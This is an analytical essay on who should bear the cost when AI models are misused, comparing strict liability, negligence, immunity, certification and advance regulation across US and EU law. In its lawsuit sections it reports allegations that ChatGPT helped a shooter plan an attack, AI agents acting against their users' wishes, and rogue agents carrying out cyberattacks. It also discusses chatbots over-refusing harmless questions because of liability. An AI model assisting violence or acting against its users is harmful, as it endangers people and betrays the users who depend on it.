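British banks could blame customers for fraud, and Anderson argues that this made the banks careless until an epidemic of fraud forced them to act. American banks spent less on security but suffered less fraud because they spent the money more effectively. Refunds had apparently not made American customers careless enough to cancel out that advantage.

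Anderson's evidence is mostly cases and industry experience, and the two countries' banks differed in other ways. But Britain's refund rule produced a similar result within one country. When receiving firms began paying for scams, those with the most fraud improved the most.

### How far other misuse resembles payment fraud

Refunds suit payment fraud unusually well. The loss is a sum of money that someone can repay, and a bank can delay the payment, whereas the developer of a voice-cloning model never sees it. The success of a rule that makes banks reimburse victims is therefore weak evidence that the same rule would work for developers. Even the British rule would not have helped Del Mastro, because her money went abroad.

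Moral hazard should be weaker for sexual deepfakes than for scams. Money can't undo the humiliation, so few women would become careless because they expected compensation. Most of the precautions they might give up are ones nobody should want them to take. If compensation gave Kelley the confidence to put her photographs back online, that would be a benefit. The moral hazard argument is even weaker for the Florida State shooting, whose victims had no useful precaution to neglect.

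The argument that compensation makes victims careless is strongest for break-ins, because an organisation can prevent many of them. If a fund repaid the accountancy firm for every attack, the firm might postpone its updates. Compensating its clients carries no such risk, since they can't install the updates. An insurer or public fund could pay the clients in full and the firm only if it had kept its software up to date.

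## Strict liability, negligence or immunity for developers

If no insurer or public fund pays the accountancy firm's clients, they may sue the developer that trained the attacker's AI agent. Suppose the clients lost $1 million and the developer can afford to pay. The liability rule determines what they would have to prove.

Under strict liability, the clients would have to show that the attacker used this developer's model and could not have done the same damage without it. Under negligence, they would also have to show that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that reasonable care would have prevented the damage. If the developer had failed to monitor its accounts, for example, they would need evidence that monitoring would have stopped this attacker. If the developer had immunity, the court would dismiss the claim even if the clients could prove all of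 this.

Any rule that lets victims sue works only if they can find out whose model the attacker used. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. And if several models are equally good, each developer can argue that the attacker would have used another one. If a court accepted this argument from all of them, the victims could hold no developer liable.

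### The case for strict liability

Weil and Shavell both favour strict liability, and Ramakrishnan sets out their arguments in order to dispute them. Applied to a developer whose model someone has misused, the case is:

1. Courts can't judge many of a developer's most important choices. Weil argues that sometimes there is no precaution a court could say the developer should have taken. Weil was writing about models that misbehave by themselves, but the same is true when a criminal finds a trick nobody had foreseen. Ramakrishnan objects that releasing a model at all can be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company breaks its duty of care if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to take. That answers Weil when a developer plainly should have kept a model back. But a court is unlikely to find that a developer should have had half as many users, or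 spent twice as much on inventing better filters.
2. A developer that pays for all the harm has reason to make those choices well, because it saves a dollar for every dollar of harm it prevents. The objection is that it may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. But most misuse does far less damage than that, and Weil's punitive damages for near misses are meant to deal with the rest.
3. The government can reward wider benefits separately. Shavell accepts that an activity may benefit people who don't pay for it, and would combine strict liability with subsidies. Weil suggests grants, tax credits and prizes. It would be very hard to measure the wider benefits of something as varied as a chatbot. However, a court that has to decide whether a release was reasonable needs much the same estimate, so negligence doesn't avoid the difficulty.

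Developers would seldom recover anything from a scammer, so in practice this rule would work much like Hay and Spier's, under which the manufacturer pays any damages the user can't.

### Strict liability for dangerous capabilities only

A narrower version would make developers strictly liable only for harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, and liable for other harm only if they were negligent. Abnormally dangerous capabilities would include designing a new pathogen but not sending e-mails quickly. Developers would then not have to pay for every misuse of a model's answers to everyday questions.

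American courts would probably not adopt this rule on their own. They have generally applied strict liability to people who carry out a dangerous activity, such as blasting, and not to companies that sell dangerous things. They also tend to exempt common activities, and using powerful AI models may soon be common. A legislature could override both limits.

It would then have to decide which capabilities trigger strict liability. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code and one that can find flaws only in simple code. These models differ in degree. Under negligence, a court can demand more care as the danger grows, whereas strict liability needs a cut-off. But the law often manages with somewhat arbitrary cut-offs, and a developer whose model fell just below the cut-off would still have to take reasonable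 care.

A model capability that helps attackers can also help defenders find their own weaknesses. Once attackers have equally good models, releasing another may help defenders more than attackers. A strictly liable developer would pay for attacks made with its model but receive nothing for the attacks it helped defenders prevent.

Misuse of the most dangerous capabilities could bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better in such cases, and gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that can choose among three safety programmes for a model that might cause $200 billion of damage.

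| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Most the developer can expect to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic programme, which costs it $60 million including expected damages, compared with $75 million for the advanced one. Under negligence, the developer would adopt the advanced programme if a court required it, because it would rather spend $50 million and owe no damages.

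These figures don't support Ramakrishnan's view that negligence would also encourage the developer to adopt the comprehensive programme. The programme costs $200 million, which is more than the developer could expect to lose by taking no precautions. If a court correctly required it, the developer would adopt only the basic programme and risk being sued. Negligence is therefore only a partial remedy for insolvency, and it works best if courts require less care than the Hand formula implies.

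### Negligence and the benefits developers can't charge for

Before a negligence case reaches a jury, a judge can decide that the company had no duty to prevent this kind of harm. American car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that their customers have driving licences.

Ramakrishnan's main argument for the rule concerns externalised benefits:

1. Some of a model's benefits go to people who pay the developer nothing. Lichtman and Posner's answer to a similar argument about intermediaries was that a business can raise its prices. That works for benefits to customers, but a developer can't send a bill to everyone whose software is safer because a programmer learned from its model.
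2. A developer that bears all the harm but earns only part of the benefit will withhold useful answers. Ramakrishnan imagines a coding tutor so good that a novice learns enough from it to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. Another model makes sending e-mail so efficient that a criminal can spread malicious software to many more computers. Few people would want either developer to pay merely for releasing a good product. One reply, which an English judge gave in 1880, is that a business that can't pay for the damage it does should close. But the developer need not close to do harm here. It could stay open and refuse to discuss safe doses of a common medicine, or stop serving the public and sell only to businesses.
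3. A court can take the wider benefits into account when it decides what was reasonable. The objection is that juries make mistakes and that even a developer that wins has to pay its lawyers, so negligence can also make it too cautious. Ramakrishnan's reply is that judges can dismiss whole categories of weak claims early, as they do with car dealers.

Suppose students would pay at most $1.5 million a year for the coding tutor's lessons on computer security, and the lessons are worth another $3 million to businesses whose software the students later make safer. A few students use what they learn to do $2 million of damage. Ignoring the cost of running the model, the lessons produce a net benefit of $2.5 million. A strictly liable developer would earn at most $1.5 million and owe $2 million, so it would stop teaching the subject. Under negligence, it would continue if it expected courts to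 find the lessons reasonable.

Paying the developer $3 million a year for the good its models do would not by itself correct this, because the developer could take the money and still save $500,000 by dropping the lessons. The subsidy changes the decision only if the developer loses it by dropping the lessons. Ramakrishnan argues that a government would therefore have to pay for particular abilities in particular circumstances, which would require much expertise and which no legislature is likely to attempt soon.

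That seems right for a chatbot that answers questions about almost everything, but it is less convincing for a product with a few known uses. For example, a government could pay a voice-cloning service to preserve the voices of people who are losing their speech, without having to estimate the value of anything else the service does.

The argument for negligence is also weaker when customers receive nearly all of the benefit. A nudification site, for example, has no wider benefits to protect. A narrator who clones her own voice mostly saves herself time, so although strict liability might still drive her away by raising the price, few other people would lose much.

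Weil also objects to negligence because victims will struggle to prove that the developer's lapse caused their loss. Nobody can trace a particular crime back through a model's inner workings to a missing safety test. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the lapse is clear. Guido Calabresi, who defined the cheapest cost avoider, later held as a federal judge that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may infer that the act caused it. This would help the accountancy firm's clients if they could show that the developer had ignored suspicious accounts, but they would still have to identify the developer first.

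### Immunity, and immunity in exchange for certification

The simplest alternative is that developers owe nothing when someone misuses a general-purpose model. The computer scientist Andrew Ng took this view in 2024. Ramakrishnan reports that Ng would limit liability to applications built for particular customers and exempt the base models underneath. On this view, Molly Kelley might be able to sue the site that made the fakes, but not the developer of a general image model the site relied on. Ramakrishnan calls complete protection for developers indefensible.

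*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) defends a safe harbour that would give developers conditional immunity. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards. A developer that chose to have one of these bodies certify it and audit it every year would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would still be liable for harm from its own use of a model.

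The case for this scheme is:

1. Misuse is the user's act, and a general technology has too many uses for its maker to answer for them all. Scam victims can't sue the phone company, and nobody would think of suing a power company because a criminal's computer ran on electricity. But a power company can't see what its customers do with the electricity, while the developer of a hosted model can read their requests. Ball's scheme partly meets this objection, because a certifier could require developers to monitor use. Ball also considers it unjust to leave taxpayers with the whole cost of policing if AI agents commit, say, 10,000 frauds a day.
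2. Courts are a poor place to write safety standards. Judges and juries have no special knowledge of AI, and the first rules would depend on whichever cases happened to reach them. Plaintiffs would also tend to sue the richest company. When a Chinese start-up released the AI agent Manus, which used models from Alibaba and Anthropic, Anthropic would have been the easiest target for a lawsuit, however little it had contributed to the harm. And only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims. The obvious objection is that half is better than the nothing they would get under immunity. Ball notes that the American fund for vaccine injuries delivers about 85 percent of its money to victims, but doesn't propose a similar fund for AI misuse.
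3. Developers would accept closer supervision in order to avoid lawsuits. They might not accept very much of it, since the scheme is voluntary. Ball's reply is that certification would also improve a developer's reputation with business customers.

The last premise is weak because developers won't pay more for protection than it is worth to them. Suppose a developer expects to spend $20 million a year on precautions and lawsuits without a certificate. It will join a certification body whose standard costs $15 million a year to meet but not one whose standard costs $25 million, even if the extra spending would prevent $100 million of harm. A better reputation raises that limit only somewhat. If victims can rarely trace a crime to a model, lawsuits are a small threat and standards have to be cheap to attract any developers, so certification can't do much to make up for weak liability.

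Competition among the private bodies could push standards still lower. As a safeguard, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, which would remove protection from every developer that body had certified. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a body known to be lax. But if a body failed to supervise one developer, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence, because doing so would also expose the careful developers it had certified to lawsuits.

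A certified developer also has little financial reason to do more than the standard requires. If account monitoring would cost $2 million and prevent $10 million of harm, but the standard requires only a filter, the developer saves $2 million by not monitoring accounts. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such protection could freeze safety practices while people know little about which ones work.

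An auditor can find problems that may never reach a court. For example, it can check every year whether staff follow up on suspicious accounts, even if no victim has traced a scam to the company. The American nuclear industry's safety institute shows that private inspectors can have real influence, although the utilities it inspects also answer to a federal regulator. Certification would probably work well for precautions that an auditor can list and verify. For other precautions, it would encourage less care than a well-run liability system, though perhaps not less than one in which hardly any victims can sue.

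Ball suggests weaker versions that would keep more of the threat of liability. Protection could end above a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage, or courts could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless victims showed otherwise. The presumption seems better suited to ordinary misuse, since almost no scam would come near the threshold.

### Product liability as a middle course

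Under product liability, a victim has to show that a company sold a defective product, and doesn't necessarily have to show that anyone there was careless. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, recommends it for AI because one mass-produced model can expose huge numbers of people to the same danger. There are three main tests for a defective design:

- **Consumer expectations:** the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.
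- **Risk-utility:** the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Most American courts now use some form of this test.
- **Reasonable alternative design:** the victim can point to another design that would have kept the benefits and reduced the risk. Few courts have adopted this stricter requirement.

If Deborah Del Mastro sued a voice service that had relied on a tick-box, she might lose under the consumer-expectations test, because the consumer was the scammer and the product did what he expected. A federal court reasoned this way after the Oklahoma City bombing when it dismissed a claim against a fertiliser company because the victims could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect.

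Del Mastro would do better under the other tests. Requiring a recorded consent statement instead of a tick-box is an obvious alternative design that would still allow honest uses. Under California's version of the risk-utility test, she would only have to show that the design was a substantial factor in her loss. The company would then have to prove that the benefits of the tick-box design outweighed its risks. This would help her because the company knows far more than she does about those benefits and risks.

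Sharkey argues that a manufacturer can also be responsible for what other people do with its product if it had reason to expect their actions. In one case, a company sold turbines without asbestos, and asbestos parts made by another company were added later. The US Supreme Court held that the turbine maker could still have a duty to warn workers. Sharkey suggests that the developer of an image generator might likewise have to warn people or build in safeguards once it learns that users are adapting the model to make sexual images of children.

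The comparison is a weaker argument for requiring safeguards than for requiring warnings. The Court's rule covered products that needed the dangerous part to work, and no image generator needs images of abuse. A warning could have protected the workers because they wanted to avoid asbestos, but it would not stop someone who wants to make such images.

Product liability is a middle course because the benefits of a design count in the developer's favour, but the victim doesn't have to reconstruct how the company made its decisions. Ramakrishnan points out that it leaves gaps. It applies only to products that are sold or distributed, so it wouldn't cover a stolen model, and it may not cover an open-weight model that a developer gives away with no commercial motive. It also focuses jurors on the model's design, when the real failure may have been that nobody followed up warnings about a customer.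 This last gap is serious for misuse, because monitoring accounts may stop more malicious users than improving a filter.

### Why liability may discourage developers from looking for risks

Another advantage of product liability, according to Sharkey, is that lawsuits bring risks to light. American drug companies know much more about their drugs than the regulator does, and the Supreme Court has said that lawsuits uncover unknown hazards and encourage companies to disclose them promptly. Negligence suits can also reveal risks, since victims' lawyers search a company's records for evidence of carelessness. Some studies have found that the resulting damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it has to pay.

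Ramakrishnan warns that any liability after the event can discourage companies from learning about risks, because a lawsuit may reveal what they already knew.

Suppose a developer suspects that a new trick defeats its filter. Investigating and repairing the flaw would cost $6 million and cut its expected damages from $8 million to $1 million. This is worth doing because it lowers the total from $8 million to $7 million. But a written report would show that the company had known about the danger, and a jury could then award punitive damages for the harm that the repair failed to prevent. If the report raises the expected damages after the repair from $1 million to $3 million, the total is $9 million, and the company is better off not investigating.

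Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that strict liability might help, because a company that has to pay anyway has less reason to hide evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote that article, now argues that it would solve only part of the problem at best. Juries would still award more against a company that had known of a danger. And since victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, evidence that a model can cause a certain kind of harm would become even more damaging to its developer.

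Liability can also encourage a developer to release a model in a riskier way. A developer that hosts its model may have records showing that a criminal used the model. If it lets people download the model instead, it has no such records, and victims will find it harder to prove their case. Under negligence, a jury can at least hold the choice of the riskier release against the developer.

Immunity removes much of this problem, but Ball's exception for recklessness brings some of it back. A developer is reckless if it knows about a serious risk and ignores it, so a developer that never investigated the risk would be harder to hold liable.

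Legislatures could give developers more reason to look for harms by treating a thorough investigation as evidence of reasonable care. Ramakrishnan suggests higher damages for developers that failed to look for harms and disclose them, or that didn't hire independent experts to do so. After a catastrophe, directors who hadn't hired such experts could be personally liable. Ramakrishnan doubts that these measures would be enough, and thinks the problem is especially serious for AI because the companies that create the risks hold so much of the knowledge needed to understand them.

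The alternative is to set rules in advance. A developer would have to test its model for dangerous uses before releasing it, and independent inspectors would have the power to check the work. Such rules don't depend on whether a victim can trace a crime to a model or whether the developer can pay for a catastrophe. They also apply to a company that already faces ruinous damages and is tempted to take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to cover them.

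Regulators may know less than the companies they supervise, come under those companies' influence or fall behind the technology. Ball adds that lawyers, doctors and other professionals whose work AI threatens could lobby a central regulator to make the models less useful, and that Congress may underfund it. These weaknesses are good reasons to let courts correct a regulator's mistakes, but they are little evidence that courts could do the job alone. Requiring companies to test for known dangers and report the results is also easier for a regulator than deciding how every model should behave. Van der Merwe and colleagues would use both liability and regulation, but would probably choose regulation if they could have only one.

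### The rules compared

The table applies only if victims can identify the model and the model made a difference to the crime. If either condition fails, developers escape liability under every rule that depends on lawsuits.

| Rule | Care induced | Activity level | What courts need to know | Who bears the residual loss | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Good, including research, up to what the developer can pay | Restrained, sometimes too much | The size of the loss | Developer | Useful answers disappear if others get most of the benefit |
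| Strict liability for dangerous capabilities, negligence otherwise | Strongest for the listed capabilities | Restrained only for those capabilities | Which capabilities count | Developer for those capabilities, victims otherwise | The harm may exceed the developer's assets |
| Negligence | Good where courts can judge it | Usually too high | Costs and effects of precautions, and wider benefits | Victims | Courts rarely judge research or scale |
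| Product liability | Good for design, weaker for monitoring | Usually too high | Risks and benefits of the design and its alternatives | Victims, unless the design was defective | It misses failures outside the design |
| Full immunity | Only what customers and reputation demand | Too high | Almost nothing | Victims | Developers have little reason to protect outsiders |
| Safe harbour for certified developers | What the certifier requires | Too high | Whether the developer had a certificate and was reckless | Victims | Developers won't join if the standard costs more than the lawsuits |
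| Rules in advance | What the regulator requires | Limited if the regulator can block a release | Little, but the regulator needs to know a great deal | Victims, unless the law adds liability | The regulator may fall behind |

The choice among these rules should depend on the product. Strict liability suits a voice-cloning service fairly well, because its customers get most of the benefit and its developer can still invent better ways to check consent. Negligence is a better rule for a general chatbot, since strict liability would discourage many answers that help people who never use the chatbot. If a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, no amount of damages would make its developer careful enough, so the model should have to pass tests before release. Courts could treat compliance with the testing rules as evidence of care but not as a complete defence, so that the developer still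 had a reason to do more than the rules required.

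## How present law divides the burden

American law includes parts of most of these rules. No federal statute settles who pays when someone misuses a generative model, so victims mostly rely on state tort law. Judges developed that law in cases involving gun dealers, therapists and publishers, among others. A claim can fail at several points before a jury compares the costs of precautions.

### Duty and breach

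A developer owes damages for carelessness only if it had a duty to take care. People normally have that duty when their own conduct creates a risk of physical harm, according to the Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law that *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites. But they usually have no duty to stop a stranger's crime. Liability therefore depends heavily on how a court describes what happened. OpenAI arguably created a risk if ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a shooting, but it looks more like a bystander if it merely failed to report him.

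The law makes exceptions for special relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a psychotherapist whose patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

Duty rules let judges dismiss weak claims early and give businesses less reason to spy on their customers for fear of a lawsuit. But who counts as the least-cost avoider does not depend on whether that party created the risk or failed to stop it. A bystander who could prevent a murder with one phone call may be the least-cost avoider and still owe no duty to act.

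If there is a duty, the victim has to identify a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. The law is closest to the economics here because the Hand formula applies. The main difference is that a jury judges each defendant separately. Suppose a voice service could have prevented a $50,000 loss for $10,000, and a transfer firm could have prevented the same loss for $1,000. A jury could find both careless, although the $1,000 precaution would have been enough.

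### Cause and the criminal's choice

The victim must then show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm. This spares companies from paying for crimes that no reasonable care would have stopped. But "probably" means a chance of more than 50 percent, which can leave a company with no reason to take a useful precaution. If reporting dangerous users to the police would stop three of every ten planned attacks, no victim could show that a report would probably have stopped the attack that hurt her. A company that reported nobody would therefore win all ten cases.

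The developer can also argue that the criminal's decision, rather than its own carelessness, was the legal cause. Courts once tended to accept this argument when the crime was deliberate. This made the criminal bear the loss, which he could have avoided simply by not committing the crime, and it protected people who had sold him things from lawsuits. But when the criminal can't pay, the victim bears the loss.

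Many courts now hold a company responsible for someone else's crime if the risk of that crime was the reason the company should have been careful. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), Florida's highest court held that a shop could be liable for selling a rifle to a drunk man who then shot his former girlfriend. Lawyers call this negligent entrustment. The ruling fits the least-cost test fairly well, because the shop's staff only had to notice that one customer was drunk.

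It is harder to show that a company aided a crime. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social networks had not aided a terrorist attack merely by knowing that the group behind it used their services and doing too little to remove the group.

A careless company may owe far more in damages than its share of the blame. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a man was shot in a shop's car park, and Florida's highest court refused to let the careless businesses reduce their liability by blaming the gunman. Florida's legislature changed this rule for property owners in 2023, but apparently not for other businesses.

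### Speech and Section 230

A claim that meets all these requirements may still fail because of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms sued the publisher of the guide they had relied on. A federal appeals court ruled for the publisher, because the ideas in a book are not a product and the publisher had no duty to check them. But in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court let murder victims' families sue the publisher of a contract-killing manual that the killer had followed. The publisher had accepted, for the sake of argument, that it meant to help criminals.

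Protecting speech has an economic purpose, since information often helps people who paid nothing for it, but the protection does not involve weighing costs. If a chatbot's answer is protected speech, the developer may owe nothing even when withholding it would have cost very little.

Courts have not settled how far this protects chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. In *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, McIntyre (2026) reports that OpenAI compares conversations with ChatGPT to books and video games. The defence looks weaker against a claim that the company should have called the police, because calling them would not have required changing what ChatGPT wrote.

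Congress overturned the Prodigy decision in 1996 with Section 230, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. This reduces the service's incentive to block too much. VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue in *Behind the Curtain* that chatbot companies probably can't rely on Section 230, since their own systems create the answers. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have already rejected the defence for chatbots.

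Platforms are in a stronger legal position than developers. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), people who had lost money to scam advertisements on Facebook sued Meta. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred their negligence claim but let them argue that Meta had broken its contract with them. Section 230 may therefore protect a platform paid to show a scam advertisement but not the developer whose model wrote it, regardless of which could have prevented the scam more cheaply.

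### The shootings at Florida State and Tumbler Ridge

The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the two people killed at Florida State University, sued OpenAI in May 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT identified the accused gunman's firearms from photographs, explained how to use them and told him how many deaths would attract national attention, according to News4JAX's *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack* (2026). She faults OpenAI for not having people review those exchanges. ChatGPT could recall the man's earlier conversations, so the family argues that OpenAI should have connected the warning signs across hundreds of chats, CyberScoop reports. Her claims include negligent entrustment and defective design. A survivor's suit also blames OpenAI for cutting back its safety testing to release models sooner.

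OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. It argues that it isn't liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The Restatement gives the second argument some support because it mainly applies product liability to tangible property. The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

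The cases from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, more directly raise the question of a duty to warn. OpenAI's safety system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for conversations about gun violence, and the company closed the account in June 2025 without telling the police. In February 2026 she killed eight people, six of them at a school, and then herself. The families, survivors, school district and provincial government have brought 41 suits, which McIntyre describes. The plaintiffs say OpenAI should have warned the police and that two of its own reviewers recommended doing so. OpenAI says it judged the threat to be below its threshold for contacting them.

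One plaintiff, whose wife was killed at the school, relies on California's rule for psychotherapists, arguing that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI answers that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. OpenAI may be reading the rule correctly, but an economist would care more about what the company knew and how much it would have cost to act.

OpenAI had already paid to detect the warning signs before the Tumbler Ridge attack, so the only remaining cost was that of referring the account to the police. Suppose each referral costs $20,000 in police time and distress to people who turn out to be harmless. If we value each of the eight lives lost at $10 million, a policy of referring such accounts is worthwhile if more than one referral in 4,000 prevents an attack like this one. Nobody knows the true rate, and a victim who sued would still have to show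 that the police would probably have stopped this particular attack.

OpenAI also argued that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases. The plaintiffs replied that the province's wrongful death rules could limit some families' compensation to little more than funeral costs. The choice of court also affects prevention, since a company that expects to pay very little for a death has less financial reason to prevent one.

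The rulings reported by early December 2026 were procedural. In the most recent, a California judge ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge killer's conversations with ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The conversations should help the public judge how clear the warnings were.

### Suits by state governments

Florida's case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, covers much more than the shooting. The state attorney general's office accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

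WFSU (2026) reports that Attorney General James Uthmeier, speaking about the shooting, asks how OpenAI could see someone plan a murder over days or weeks without stepping in or alerting the authorities. The state also calls the company's protections for minors inadequate. OpenAI replies that it predicts users' ages, gives parents tools to monitor their children, and applies stricter settings when it is unsure of someone's age, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

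A federal judge sent Florida's case against OpenAI back to state court in September, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Later that month, the state asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing models without guardrails from an outside party and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The court appears not to have ruled on that request yet. If it granted the order, it would be setting safety rules in advance, much as a regulator does.

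Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states' main complaint is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The precautions at issue are mostly accurate marketing and better checks on children's ages and data. The states also cite agents that acted against their users' wishes, and Iowa's suit includes a separate count about OpenAI's testing of these agents.

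A state suing over deceptive marketing avoids some of the difficulties that victims face, because it can usually seek penalties without proving that the misleading statement caused a particular crime. But these penalties aren't tied to the harm that a precaution would have prevented, so they may be much too high or too low to encourage the right amount of care. They also generally go to the government, so victims still have to sue for compensation themselves.

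### Statutes and bills

Nguyen and colleagues explain that a 2026 Colorado law divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame. The provision applies only to discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems materially influenced, so it does not cover voice-cloning scams.

Florida's attorney general has proposed a law under which technology companies whose chatbots take part in crimes would face heavy fines, payments to victims and supervision by a monitor, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. The law's effect would depend heavily on what counts as taking part and whether a careful company had a defence. Without a defence, such a company could have to pay the victim's whole loss plus a fine, and might make its chatbot refuse many harmless questions to avoid the risk.

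US senators from both parties called on 30 September for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes the target as misuse, but the senators' leading example was cyberattacks by rogue agents, which may involve no malicious user. The two need different rules, because developers can train an agent to behave better but can't do the same for a malicious user. The FAIRR Act, the bill on securities violations, more clearly targets what users do, though neither proposal is law.

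### The European Union's product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, settled the argument about whether software is a product. It covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A business that builds such software into a commercial product is liable instead, so in some cases the burden moves from the developer to the deployer.

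A victim doesn't have to prove that the company was careless, but must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. The directive's preamble extends this to misuse that is "not unreasonable", such as a lapse of concentration by someone operating a machine. It is doubtful whether fraud or murder would qualify. A court might decide that the public is entitled to a voice service that checks consent, or that a product only has to be safe for people who use it in good faith.

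If the product is defective, a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce what the company owes. The preamble gives the example of a criminal who exploits a security flaw. The company can try to recover the money from him, but if he can't pay, the company bears the loss instead of the victim. This resembles Hay and Spier's rule for manufacturers, and it means much of the American argument about the criminal's choice doesn't apply. But the example only partly matches misuse, because that criminal attacks a product the victim uses, while a scammer is the voice service's own customer.

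Courts can reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was at fault, for instance because she didn't install an update.

The directive also covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or invasions of privacy. Molly Kelley could therefore claim only if the fake pictures had made her ill. The accountancy firm's clients would probably get nothing, because the thief copied their records without destroying them.

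In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims under national law easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to the AI's output. Victims would still have had to show that the output caused their loss. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Victims with purely financial losses therefore still depend on each member state's fault rules, and usually have to prove both that someone was careless and that the carelessness caused their loss.

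### The cloned voice in California and Europe

Suppose a mother loses 5,400 dollars or euros to a fake kidnapping like the one that deceived Deborah Del Mastro, then spends 4,000 on treatment for diagnosed trauma. She knows which service cloned the voice and that it relied on a tick-box.

In California, her claim for the 5,400 would probably fail at the first step. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's highest court refused to compensate local businesses that lost income because of a gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage. Her claim for the cost of treatment would also be difficult, since courts often refuse to compensate distress without a physical injury. If a court accepted both claims, California's rule of joint liability for economic losses would let her collect the whole sum from the service, minus her own share of the fault. If she were 20 percent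 at fault, she would receive 7,520.

The transfer firm would owe Del Mastro nothing. Federal law makes financial firms refund electronic payments that a customer did not authorise, but she sent this money herself. She could cancel a transfer abroad within half an hour if nobody had collected the money, but her caller kept her on the phone for much longer than that.

In Europe, the directive would not cover the 5,400 either. It could cover the 4,000 if a court found the service defective, and the service would then owe the full amount even though the scammer contributed to the harm. The payment rules agreed in November 2025 would not help her, because the scammer did not pose as her bank. National law might help, depending on the country. French law generally compensates financial losses caused by carelessness, while German law usually does not.

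The table assumes that the scammer has vanished, that the mother was not at fault and that a European court finds the service defective.

| Who pays | California, most likely | Germany | France, if she also proves carelessness and its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice service | 0 | 4,000 | 9,400 |
| Transfer firm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Victim | 9,400 | 5,400 | 0 |

The transfer firm pays nothing in any of the three places, although it was probably the least-cost avoider.

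## Fairness between developers, users and victims

A rule that charges the transfer firm nothing is inefficient if the firm could have prevented the scam most cheaply. But an efficient rule can seem unfair. Suppose each year men use public photographs of 10,000 women to make sexual deepfakes that do $5 million of harm. The women could prevent this by taking their photographs down, which would cost each $100 a year in lost contacts and customers, or $1 million in total. The image service could prevent it with a filter that costs $1.5 million. The women are the least-cost avoiders, so an efficient rule would leave the loss on any woman who kept her photographs up.

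Most people would probably object to that rule. Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025) reports that 84 percent of Americans think people should be protected from unauthorised AI copies of their voice or likeness.

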